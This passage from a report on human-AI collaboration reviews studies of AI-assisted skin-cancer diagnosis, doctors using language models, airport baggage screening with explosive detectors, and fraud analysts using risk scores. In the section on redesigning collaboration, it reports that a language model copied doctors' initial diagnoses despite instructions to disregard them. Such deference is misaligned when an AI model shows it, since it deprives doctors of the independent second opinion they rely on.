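If an independent judgment protects people, it may help to have them decide before they see the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting participants into two groups. One group diagnosed each image alone, then revised their answer with the AI's help. The other saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered the image with that answer hidden.

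In the abstract of their preprint, the researchers wrote that showing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, for both lay people and physicians. The detailed results are weaker. Final accuracy was the same whether or not the AI came first. Among lay people, the share who were deferential was about 8 percentage points higher when the AI came first, but this difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that received language-model explanations. These figures also depend on the flawed measure of deference. In the abstract of the 2026 Nature Medicine version, as reproduced on a Stanford University publications list, the researchers say only that showing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stay close to the first answer seen.

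Zewe nevertheless reports that it might be more effective to make users give a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But in Liu and colleagues' review of 52 clinical studies, teams gained more when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together. Both could be true, since committing to an answer may make people slower to accept the AI's corrections as well as its errors. The better order would then depend on how often the AI is right and which errors do more harm.

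### Assisted clinicians and a stronger AI

AI helps doctors diagnose skin cancer when its advice is mostly good. Krakowski and colleagues pooled ten studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. With AI, sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Because both rose, clinicians must have become better at telling cancer from other lesions, not just quicker to suspect it. Clinicians outside dermatology improved more (by about 13 percentage points in sensitivity and 11 in specificity) than dermatologists (about 5 and 8).

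Only three of the ten studies took place in clinics. In most of the studies, clinicians judged the same case first without AI and then with it, so some of the gain may come from a second look. The analysis doesn't include AI alone, so it measures only how much better clinicians do with AI than without it.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, using PanDerm, an AI model they trained on more than two million skin images. In one experiment, 41 clinicians chose among seven diagnoses for images from the same benchmark that Tschandl and colleagues had used. The clinicians were right 69% of the time alone and 80% with PanDerm. PanDerm alone was right 81% of the time, and its lead over the assisted clinicians could easily be chance. The least skilled clinicians gained 17 percentage points from using PanDerm, and the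 most skilled gained 6. With a better AI than in the first experiment five years earlier, assisted clinicians were more accurate, but they still only matched the AI alone.

In a second experiment, 37 readers, from trainees and general practitioners to dermatologists, diagnosed 128 skin conditions from ordinary photographs. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is an exact match, they averaged 2.83 alone and 3.08 with PanDerm, while PanDerm alone averaged 3.6. The human-AI teams therefore did worse than the AI alone, as has also happened in some tests of doctors who use chatbots for open-ended diagnosis.

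Yan and colleagues think the gap arises because clinicians accept the AI's suggestions selectively, and they regard this as a healthy balance that preserves clinicians' independence. But in this experiment the clinicians evidently lost more by rejecting good suggestions than they gained by rejecting bad ones. Clinicians with dermatology training changed 13% of their diagnoses after seeing PanDerm's output, and generalists changed 29%.

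### Realistic cases and the most experienced dermatologists

Benchmarks may overstate how well an AI would do in a clinic. Anriot and colleagues tested PanDerm and an older neural network on 1,117 cases that deliberately included rare and difficult growths and images of uneven quality. They compared the AI systems with 652 physicians, who saw each patient's history along with the images. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* gives the accuracy of each group in choosing among nine diagnostic categories:

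| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient information | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |

Only the most experienced dermatologists beat the best version of PanDerm, by a statistically significant two points. Doctors with 3 to 10 years of experience roughly matched it. The average for all physicians reflects a young group, whose median age was 33 according to *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, a French summary of the study from the Institut national du cancer.

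PanDerm did worse when it received more information. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the researchers attributed this partly to distribution shift, because the clinical photographs were more complex than those PanDerm was trained on. Giving an AI the same contextual information as people may therefore not be enough to remove people's advantage.

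The best performer also depended on the question. When the question was only whether a growth was malignant, the image-only version of PanDerm had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for physicians overall. Its specificity was 94%, so its sensitivity must have been only about 70%. The most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity of any group.

Anriot and colleagues suggested that AI could act as a safety net for novices and a second reader for experts. Their experiment compared doctors with AI but did not test them working together, so it supports neither proposal directly. The experts' lead means they had something to contribute, but the planted-error experiment raised the question of whether they would have kept that lead after seeing PanDerm's errors.

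### Human review in a British clinic

Evidence from routine care is scarcer. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) follows the first 1,230 suspicious growths that an AI system called DERM assessed for an NHS hospital trust in northwest England. DERM sorted the referrals, and a dermatologist remotely reviewed every case that DERM would have discharged. NHS policy now allows hospitals to drop that review.

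The reviewers examined 311 cases for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis. They discharged 231 and sent 80 to a clinic, where doctors found four cancers, none of them melanomas, that DERM had judged benign. The review therefore caught errors that the AI would have made alone, but it also led to 76 other appointments. Nobody took tissue samples from the 231 discharged growths, so the number of cancers that both DERM and the reviewers missed is unknown.

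Among growths that doctors sampled, DERM's sensitivity was 95.3% and its specificity 21%. For dermatologists, who could see DERM's diagnosis, the figures were 88.5% and 61%. The 88.5% counts only the dermatologist's leading diagnosis. The dermatologists were suspicious enough to order a tissue sample in all these cases, including those where they thought cancer was not the most likely explanation, so the figures don't show that they missed more cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms.

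## Doctors using language models for diagnosis

Large language models are more general than the AI systems that read mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images, which each do one job. A doctor can describe a patient to a language model in ordinary words, ask what might be wrong and dispute the answer. This could remove one weakness of earlier human-AI teams, in which people received a prediction they could not question.

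### The first trial with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran the trial that most later ones respond to. In late 2023, they recruited 50 American doctors in general specialties, about half of them still in training. All the doctors could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training.

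For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on each case three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand.

The median score was 74% for doctors with the usual resources, 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The estimated benefit of access to GPT-4 was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

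The 92% is a share of the points available, not the share of cases in which GPT-4 identified the right disease. Of the 19 points for each case, only two are for the final diagnosis, while twelve are for listing findings for and against the three diagnoses. A chatbot can write such lists in seconds, but a doctor short of time may leave out findings they have considered. The figure also comes from only 18 answers. GPT-4's estimated lead over doctors without it was 16 points, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 30.

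### Why access helped so little

Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts. The doctors had no training in using GPT-4, and eight of the 50 had never used a chatbot of this kind. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists two other proposed explanations. Doctors may have stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial tested none of these explanations.

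Later experiments suggest that doctors do dismiss many correct suggestions. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists. Doctors in the AI group answered each case, saw a prepared suggestion from GPT-5 without having to write a prompt, and could then revise their answer. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left the other 93 wrong.

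The doctors could not have beaten GPT-5 after rejecting 93 of its correct suggestions, even if they had caught every one of its errors. GPT-5 missed the diagnosis about 23% of the time, which comes to roughly 64 errors if the AI group gave about half of the trial's 556 answers.

Wrong advice did little damage. Bentegeac and colleagues report that only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. However, the 69 appears to include answers where GPT-5 was also right, so the risk from wrong advice was probably higher than one in 69. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that doctors were similarly reluctant to change their answers. Doctors who were wrong corrected their diagnosis only 35% to 47% of the time when an AI disagreed with them, depending on the doctor.

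Doctors also leave out good advice from language models about what to do next. A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, first released in 2025) reports an April 2026 experiment in which 101 doctors wrote plans for cases that generalists might refer to a specialist. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but doctors who used it still scored below leading models working alone. Those who consulted it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans.

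If the doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice. The doctors and the model therefore each had something to contribute. But the scoring counted only medical harm to the patient, not cost, so it may have favored long plans that a clinic could not afford to follow.

### Redesigning the collaboration

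Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve how doctors and the model work together. They reused the six cases and the scoring from the 2024 trial, and instructed a version of GPT-4 to act as a collaborator. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, doctors committed to an answer, then pasted it into the chat along with the case. The AI could then compare the two opinions, point out disagreements and criticize each diagnosis. Doctors could discuss the case with it before giving a final answer.

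Doctors scored 75% on average without AI, 82% when they used the AI for a second opinion and 85% when they saw its opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87%. Its lead over the two groups that used it could be due to chance, as could the difference between those groups. But on the points for the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher than the second-opinion group, by 8.9 percentage points. In the second-opinion group, the score on these points rose in 36% of cases after the doctor consulted the AI and fell in 8%.

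The AI's second opinion was less independent than the researchers had intended. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it had answered first. Language models tend to agree with their users, and this one did so even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard the doctor's answer. Having the doctor answer first may protect the doctor's judgment from the AI's influence, but the AI should also assess the case before it sees the doctor's diagnoses.

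Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over the 2024 trial. However, the doctors' greater use of AI may also have contributed, since about 39% of them used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial.

Training is another proposed remedy. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues found that access to a model had a very large benefit for doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. They presented this as evidence that such training is needed, but both groups had taken the course, so the trial did not test the effect of training.

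Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RareLens*, tested a system that combines the reasoning of several language models about rare diseases. They counted a success only when every stage of a case was right, from recognizing the risk to predicting the outcome. The table compares the trials that report all three scores:

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
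| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The first four rows use the reasoning score, while Bentegeac and colleagues counted how often the right diagnosis was among the top three. Even so, the AI alone scores highest in every row, including those with newer models.

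Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. In a second trial by Goh's group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage five patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. But *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the doctors with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone.

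### Pooling independent opinions

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, did find synergy, using a different arrangement in which doctors and models did not see each other's answers. They took 40,762 responses that doctors had already given to 2,133 written cases on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for medical professionals. They then asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case. Software matched different names for the same disease and combined the doctors' and models' lists with a formula.

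Each member of a group has a weight *w*, based on accuracy in a separate set of cases. All doctors share one weight. A diagnosis in position *r* on a member's list earns *w*/*r* points, and the diagnosis with the most points goes to the top of the pooled list.

Suppose a model has a weight of 1.2 and a doctor 0.8. The model ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, and the doctor lists only the clot. Pneumonia gets 1.2 points. The clot gets 0.6 from the model and 0.8 from the doctor, and its total of 1.4 puts it first, although the more accurate member ranked pneumonia first. If the doctor had instead named heart failure, which the model did not list, it would have got 0.8 points and pneumonia would have stayed first. A single doctor can therefore move a diagnosis already on the model's list into first place, but needs support from others to put a new one there.

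One doctor combined with one model did better than either alone, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. Adding more doctors helped further. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, a doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time. A doctor and a model also chose the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did.

Pooling avoids two problems that arise when one doctor sees the AI's answer. First, the doctor must decide how much to trust the AI in each case, and the chest X-ray and kidney experiments show how badly doctors can misjudge this. The formula instead uses a fixed weight based on past results. Second, a doctor who has seen the AI's answer may repeat its mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Pooling combines opinions formed separately, which preserves the differences that make a second opinion useful.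 In the skin cancer research, averaging doctors' votes with a network's probabilities improved accuracy in the same way.

However, a formula cannot detect that a case is unusual, and a hospital would probably still want a doctor to make the final decision. That doctor might mishandle the pooled list, as other doctors have mishandled advice from a single model. Zöller and colleagues call for experiments on this. They also suggest limiting the cost by consulting another doctor only when the first doctor and the models disagree, or when the first doctor is unsure.

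The models in the study were also weak by current standards. They left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and adding people helped the best model least. Newer models may make fewer errors for doctors to correct. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared eight doctors in Poland with five AI systems. All five systems missed the diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of these, none of the doctors observed found it either. This is a small sample of unusually hard cases, but it provides little evidence that doctors can make diagnoses that the best systems miss.

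Other models can also supply some of the variety that people provide. Wu and colleagues found that a model improved more by reviewing a different model's plan than by reviewing its own. But adding models did not always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

### What written cases leave out

The "AI alone" in these trials relied on human work, because someone had to examine the patient, order tests and decide which facts mattered before the case could be written up. Goh and colleagues warn against treating their result as support for unsupervised diagnosis, partly because clinicians had selected and summarized the information. In the Human Diagnosis Project, editors also check that each case contains enough information to reach the right answer, whereas the information available about a real patient may not be enough.

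In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors gathered the information themselves by questioning virtual patients by voice in 260 consultations. In some, an AI assistant followed the conversation and suggested diagnoses and further questions. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctors without it could not look anything up, which probably exaggerates the benefit. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

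When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, it matched 56% of first answers from doctors who could see it and 39% of those from doctors who could not. The difference could be due to chance, but the 39% measures how often a doctor and an AI make the same mistake when both depend on the same conversation.

Trials with real patients have been less encouraging than those with written cases. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, worked with OpenAI on an assistant that warns clinicians about possible errors. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which covered 39,849 visits, independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had the assistant. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomized trial of 9,691 patients. Clinicians with the assistant wrote better notes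 and recorded more appropriate diagnoses, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. Statistical adjustment reversed this difference, but it was still compatible with no effect.

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% and partly in another 57%.

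A study at two Nigerian clinics suggests another reason better notes may not mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers draft a plan for each patient, then gave them feedback from a language model and let them revise it. Academic doctors who read the notes rated the assisted plans more highly, but doctors who examined the same patients in person saw little or no improvement. The academic reviewers and the AI both depended on what the health worker had written, so a plan could fit the notes and still not suit the patient.

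Neither the Kenyan trial nor the Nigerian study let the AI treat patients by itself, so both measure only augmentation.

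## Airport baggage screening: finding rare threats

Unlike the clinic studies, experiments on airport baggage screening can show how the AI would have done alone, because the researchers decide in advance which images it will mark. Screening also resembles targeting in two ways that medicine does not. Screeners look for dangerous objects that someone may have hidden, and almost everything they see is harmless.

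### What screeners and detectors do

Screeners inspect X-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives and bombs, and many airports give them at most 15 seconds per image. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually joined by wires, and screeners learn in training to recognize these parts. A bare explosive is the charge alone. It often looks like a harmless lump of organic material, and someone could add the other parts after passing the checkpoint, according to *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss research center CASRA.

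Automated detectors analyze the same images for explosive material, and airports use their alarms in two ways. When the alarm is advice, a red frame appears around the suspicious area and the screener decides whether the bag needs a secondary search, in which another officer opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. Under "automated decision", every bag with an alarm goes to secondary search regardless of the screener's judgment. Detectors that meet a common European standard flag 75% to 90% of explosives and 6% to 20% of harmless bags, according to Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*. Newer scanners, which build a three-dimensional image, may bring the false alarm rate below 5%.

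### Why nearly every alarm is false

Suppose that one bag in 10,000 contains a threat, and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. A million bags would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only about one alarm in 556 is true. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would still leave 111 false alarms for every true one. Among bags that don't trigger an alarm, only about one in 95,000 contains a threat. Screeners therefore learn to dismiss alarms, which can become under-reliance, and to trust the detector when it raises no alarm, which can become automation bias. Teams that monitor computer networks for attacks also face large numbers of false alerts.

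The alarms are still useful because a bag with an alarm is 18 times as likely to contain a threat as the average bag, and an unnecessary search takes only a few minutes. Searching every bag with an alarm is worthwhile if missing a threat does more than about 556 times as much harm as an unnecessary search, as missing a bomb on an aircraft plainly does.

### The low-prevalence effect

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared 50% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In other experiments with untrained people, miss rates reached 40% or more when at most one image in ten contained a target.

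The usual explanation is that people change how much evidence they need before they report a target. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, separates this threshold from a person's ability to tell threats from harmless objects. It measures the ability as:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of threats the person flags, F is the share of harmless images they flag, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone with a d′ of 2 could flag 93% of threats and 30% of harmless images. With the same ability but a stricter threshold, that person would flag 70% of threats and 7% of harmless images. The miss rates of 7% and 30% are the ones Wolfe found, but the false-alarm rates are only illustrative.

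Among 1,000 images with ten threats, the stricter threshold would produce about 72 errors instead of 298, so it makes sense if all errors matter equally. But it would miss three of the ten threats instead of fewer than one, and when the threat is a bomb, the reduction in false alarms doesn't justify the extra misses.

Experiments support this account. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who search for rarer targets make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, and decide faster that nothing is there. They also look directly at fewer objects in each image, so a change of threshold isn't the whole explanation. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* similarly names two likely causes: people apply a stricter threshold to each object, and they tend to end the search too soon.

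Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. Officers of the US Transportation Security Administration show it, as do radiologists looking for rare cancers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% among baggage screeners, but that figure does not show how many of those misses were due to rarity.

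Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common and telling people whether each answer was right. False alarms also rose, which suggests that the bursts lowered people's threshold for reporting a target more than they improved their ability to spot one.

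### Projecting fictional threats into real bags

Many airports use a similar remedy called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener responds as if the threat were real and then learns it was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists three purposes for it: to make threats less rare, to give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never receive, and to measure their performance.

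Together with undercover tests, the projections raise the share of images that contain a threat to about 2% to 4%. This is hundreds of times the rate in the example above, but people in the laboratory research still missed more targets at 2% than at 50%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found, in an experiment modeled on breast screening, that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

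Even if projection does little for vigilance, it gives airports two things that armed forces mostly lack: an estimate of how many threats each screener misses during ordinary work, and outcome feedback for screeners, which Berger and colleagues thought could help people learn when to trust an AI.

### How often screeners overrule correct alarms

Adrian Schwaninger's research group in Switzerland has run a series of experiments in which working screeners use simulated detectors. In one, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with three detectors. The first resembled those in airports at the time, the second raised fewer alarms, and the third was active for only a quarter of bags. The CASRA newsletter reports the results:

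| Detector | Explosives marked | False alarms | Share of alarms that were true | Share of alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners accepted a smaller share of alarms when fewer of them were true. This alone does not prove that false alarms made them careless, because a perfect screener would accept only true alarms, and therefore also only 30% of the typical detector's alarms. But with the typical detector, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. Even if they had spotted every bare explosive that the detector missed, they would have found only about 57% of them, compared with 86% for the detector alone.

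Hügli and colleagues call this a strong "cry-wolf effect", in which people who have experienced many false alarms begin to ignore true ones. But reducing false alarms did not solve the problem. Even when the detector's false-alarm rate was only 5%, screeners using it found fewer bare explosives than the detector alone. Screeners would also face a harder task in an airport than in the experiment. If one bag in 10,000 contained a threat, only about one in 2,300 of the typical detector's alarms would be true.

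The screeners did much better with complete bombs. They found 79% to 88% of them whichever detector they used, far more than the two weaker detectors marked. They also cleared most of the typical detector's false alarms, so they sent about as many harmless bags to be searched as they did with the other two. They judged alarms well when they knew what a bomb's parts looked like, but badly when the explosive looked like an ordinary lump.

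### Bombs inside electronics

The 2022 experiment tested the effect of difficulty more directly. Every threat was inside a laptop or another electrical device, which conceals a bomb's parts. Huegli and colleagues randomly assigned 100 screeners to three groups. The first group had no detector and saw the devices in separate trays. The second saw them in trays and had a detector. The third also had a detector, but the devices were inside packed bags, as many airports now allow. For both groups with a detector, experts had placed red frames on 12 of the 16 bombs and on 34 harmless images.

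The screeners' responses to marked and unmarked bombs imply these results per 100 bombs:

| | Device in a tray | Device in a bag |
|---|---|---|
| Detector marked the bomb | 75 | 75 |
| Detector marked it and the screener accepted the alarm | 43.5 | 34.5 |
| Detector missed it and the screener found it | 10 | 4.5 |
| Total that the team found | 53.5 | 39 |

In both groups the team did far worse than the detector alone. Screeners dismissed 42% of the true alarms when the device was in a tray and 54% when it was in a bag. The detector was equally accurate in both cases, so the increase must be because the bag images were harder to interpret.

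Screeners with a detector found more bombs in trays than screeners without one, which is augmentation. But their false alarms nearly doubled, so some of the gain may have come from a greater readiness to flag bags. The team's false-alarm rate with trays was about 9%, roughly the same as the detector's. That comparison is slightly unfair to the screeners, who were also looking for guns and knives, while the detector was only for explosives.

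Screeners missed 60% of the unmarked bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the detector. That may not explain all of the misses, since a well-hidden bomb is hard to see with or without a machine, and each screener saw only four unmarked bombs. How much screeners said they trusted the detector in a questionnaire did not predict how often they followed it, so an organization cannot find out who over-relies on a machine just by asking.

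### When screeners beat the detector

A later experiment had the opposite result and showed clear synergy. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners with a detector about as accurate as the one in the electronics experiment. It marked 75% of bombs, with a false-alarm rate of 7%, but this time the bombs were not inside electronics. The screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, and their false-alarm rate did not exceed the detector's. To reach 90%, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the detector missed.

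The easier bombs probably explain most of the difference, but the detector's alarms were also correct more often, with 48 of 80 true compared with 12 of 46 in the electronics experiment. Threats were also common, with a gun, knife or bomb in 24% of the images, and the researchers expect screeners to do worse where threats are rare.

The experiment mainly tested what happens when an alarm draws attention to the wrong place. For some screeners, all of the false alarms fell on harmless bags, while for others, some or all fell on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. The second group's miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher, possibly because they stopped searching once they had dealt with the marked area. A detector can thus make people worse at finding threats it wasn't designed to detect. Detectors that mark guns and knives directly could reduce this problem or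 create new distractions. CASRA (2025) tracked screeners' eye movements to see whether they look less carefully with such a detector, but had not analyzed the data when it described the experiment that June.

A person's contribution also shrinks as the machine improves. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had students at Tsinghua University screen images of subway passengers' bags with a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. With simple "danger" and "safe" messages, the team's d′ was 70% higher than the detector's when the detector was 70% accurate, 41% higher at 80% accuracy and 11% higher at 90%. When the 90% accurate detector also showed a confidence level, the team did worse than the detector alone, with a d′ of 1.87 against 2.56.

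This is weak evidence, because only six students used each detector. Zhou also excluded a participant who was less accurate than the detector, assuming he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. Excluding people because they did worse than the detector makes human-AI teams look better compared with AI alone. Still, the shrinking gain agrees with the results from chess and the meta-analyses.

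### Alarm as advice or as an order to search

If screeners dismiss so many true alarms, airports could instead search every bag that triggers one. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared three arrangements at two international airports: no detector, a detector whose alarms screeners could dismiss, and a detector whose alarms always led to a search. Automatic searches led to the best detection and slightly more false alarms, at a rate the researchers considered acceptable. When screeners could dismiss alarms, the detector helped experienced screeners detect only bare explosives better, but it helped those with less than a year in the job detect both bare explosives and complete bombs better.

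The electronics experiment suggests how large the benefit could be. If every alarm led to a search, the search always found the bomb, and screeners still found the same share of unmarked bombs, detection would rise from 53.5% to 85% for devices in trays and from 39% to 79.5% for devices in bags. Both rates would exceed the detector's 75% alone because screeners would find some of the bombs it missed. The share of harmless images leading to a search would also rise, from roughly 9% when screeners could dismiss alarms to about 18% for devices in trays, and from roughly 4% to about 13% for devices in bags.

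The CASRA newsletter calls searching 20% of bags impractical. But it cites computer simulations in which checkpoints could search every bag that triggered an alarm, without extra staff, if the false-alarm rate was about 5%. The Swiss researchers therefore recommend sending all bags with alarms to secondary search, while screeners continue to check every image for guns, knives and any bombs that didn't trigger an alarm.

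Under this arrangement, the screener can add a search but cannot veto one, so human error cannot remove any of the detector's correct alarms. Automatic searches are safe because a search is a cautious action and because an officer who opens the bag can see what the X-ray image could not show. The automatic response to a targeting alarm would be a strike, which is neither cautious nor a way to check the alarm.

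### Clearing bags that nobody has looked at

Airports are moving toward showing screeners only the images that trigger alarms. Bielby (2026) reported that a European aviation body certified a Smiths Detection detector for "alarm-only" screening in April 2026, after the Netherlands and Germany had approved it. The detector marks prohibited items automatically, so staff can skip the routine review of other images. Canada's airport screening authority, CATSA, has begun preliminary tests of a similar mode at its own test facility and is arranging an airport trial, according to its *Beyond the Checkpoint*. Neither account gives detection rates. *Singapore's Changi Airport tests AI security screening*, an Air Freight News article, reports early trial results in which AI matched or outperformed human screeners at flagging some prohibited items, which doesn't establish how well it detects others.

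With the detector in the base-rate example, if people viewed only the images that triggered an alarm, they would view about 50,000 images instead of a million. Threats would be 18 times as common among those images, which might weaken the low-prevalence effect a little, though 99.8% of the images would still be harmless. Nobody would see the ten threats that the detector missed.

How much alarm-only screening reduces detection depends on whether screeners would have found the threats that the detector misses. In the 2025 experiment, screeners found most of the ordinary bombs that the detector missed, so alarm-only screening would have cut detection from at least 90% to at most 75%. They found only 18% of the missed bombs in electronics inside bags, so detection of those would have fallen much less. Zhou's students seem to have weighed the risk similarly. In interviews, those with the least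 accurate detector, which would have hidden 9 of every 30 threats, called alarm-only screening unacceptable. Those with the most accurate detector, which would have hidden 3 of 30, were willing to use it.

The result also depends on what happens after an alarm. If every alarm leads to a search, the team can find everything that the detector marks. If a screener may dismiss the alarm on screen, the arrangement combines triage with a veto, as supervised targeting often does. At the rates in the electronics experiment, such a team would find 34.5% of the bombs in packed bags, less than half the share that the detector marked.

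## Fraud detection and security monitoring: sorting alerts

Online shops and computer-security teams already let software clear cases that no person reviews, which airports are only beginning to test with bags. The software scores payments or network events for risk, clears most of them, may block the riskiest, and sends a limited number to analysts.

At one large online merchant, a model scored each payment from 0 to 1,000 for its risk of fraud. The system approved payments that scored under 500 (82% of the total) and declined those that scored over 617 (3%). Analysts reviewed the payments in between, along with some others that the merchant's own rules flagged. Software alone decided roughly 80% of payments, and people mostly reviewed the uncertain cases. This split is similar to the best division of labor calculated for chest X-rays.

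### Fraud analysts with scores and explanations

Two experiments tested whether the model helped this merchant's analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first, by a team mostly from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), by a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai, repeats the experiment with a more realistic design.

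The same three professional analysts took part in both. They began with the transaction data alone, such as the addresses, the device and the card's history. They then also saw the model's score, and finally an explanation listing the six factors that had most affected the score. Three different methods produced the explanations, so the table gives ranges for them:

| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds | 2022: revenue lost |
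|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 58–67 | 9.7–11.6% |

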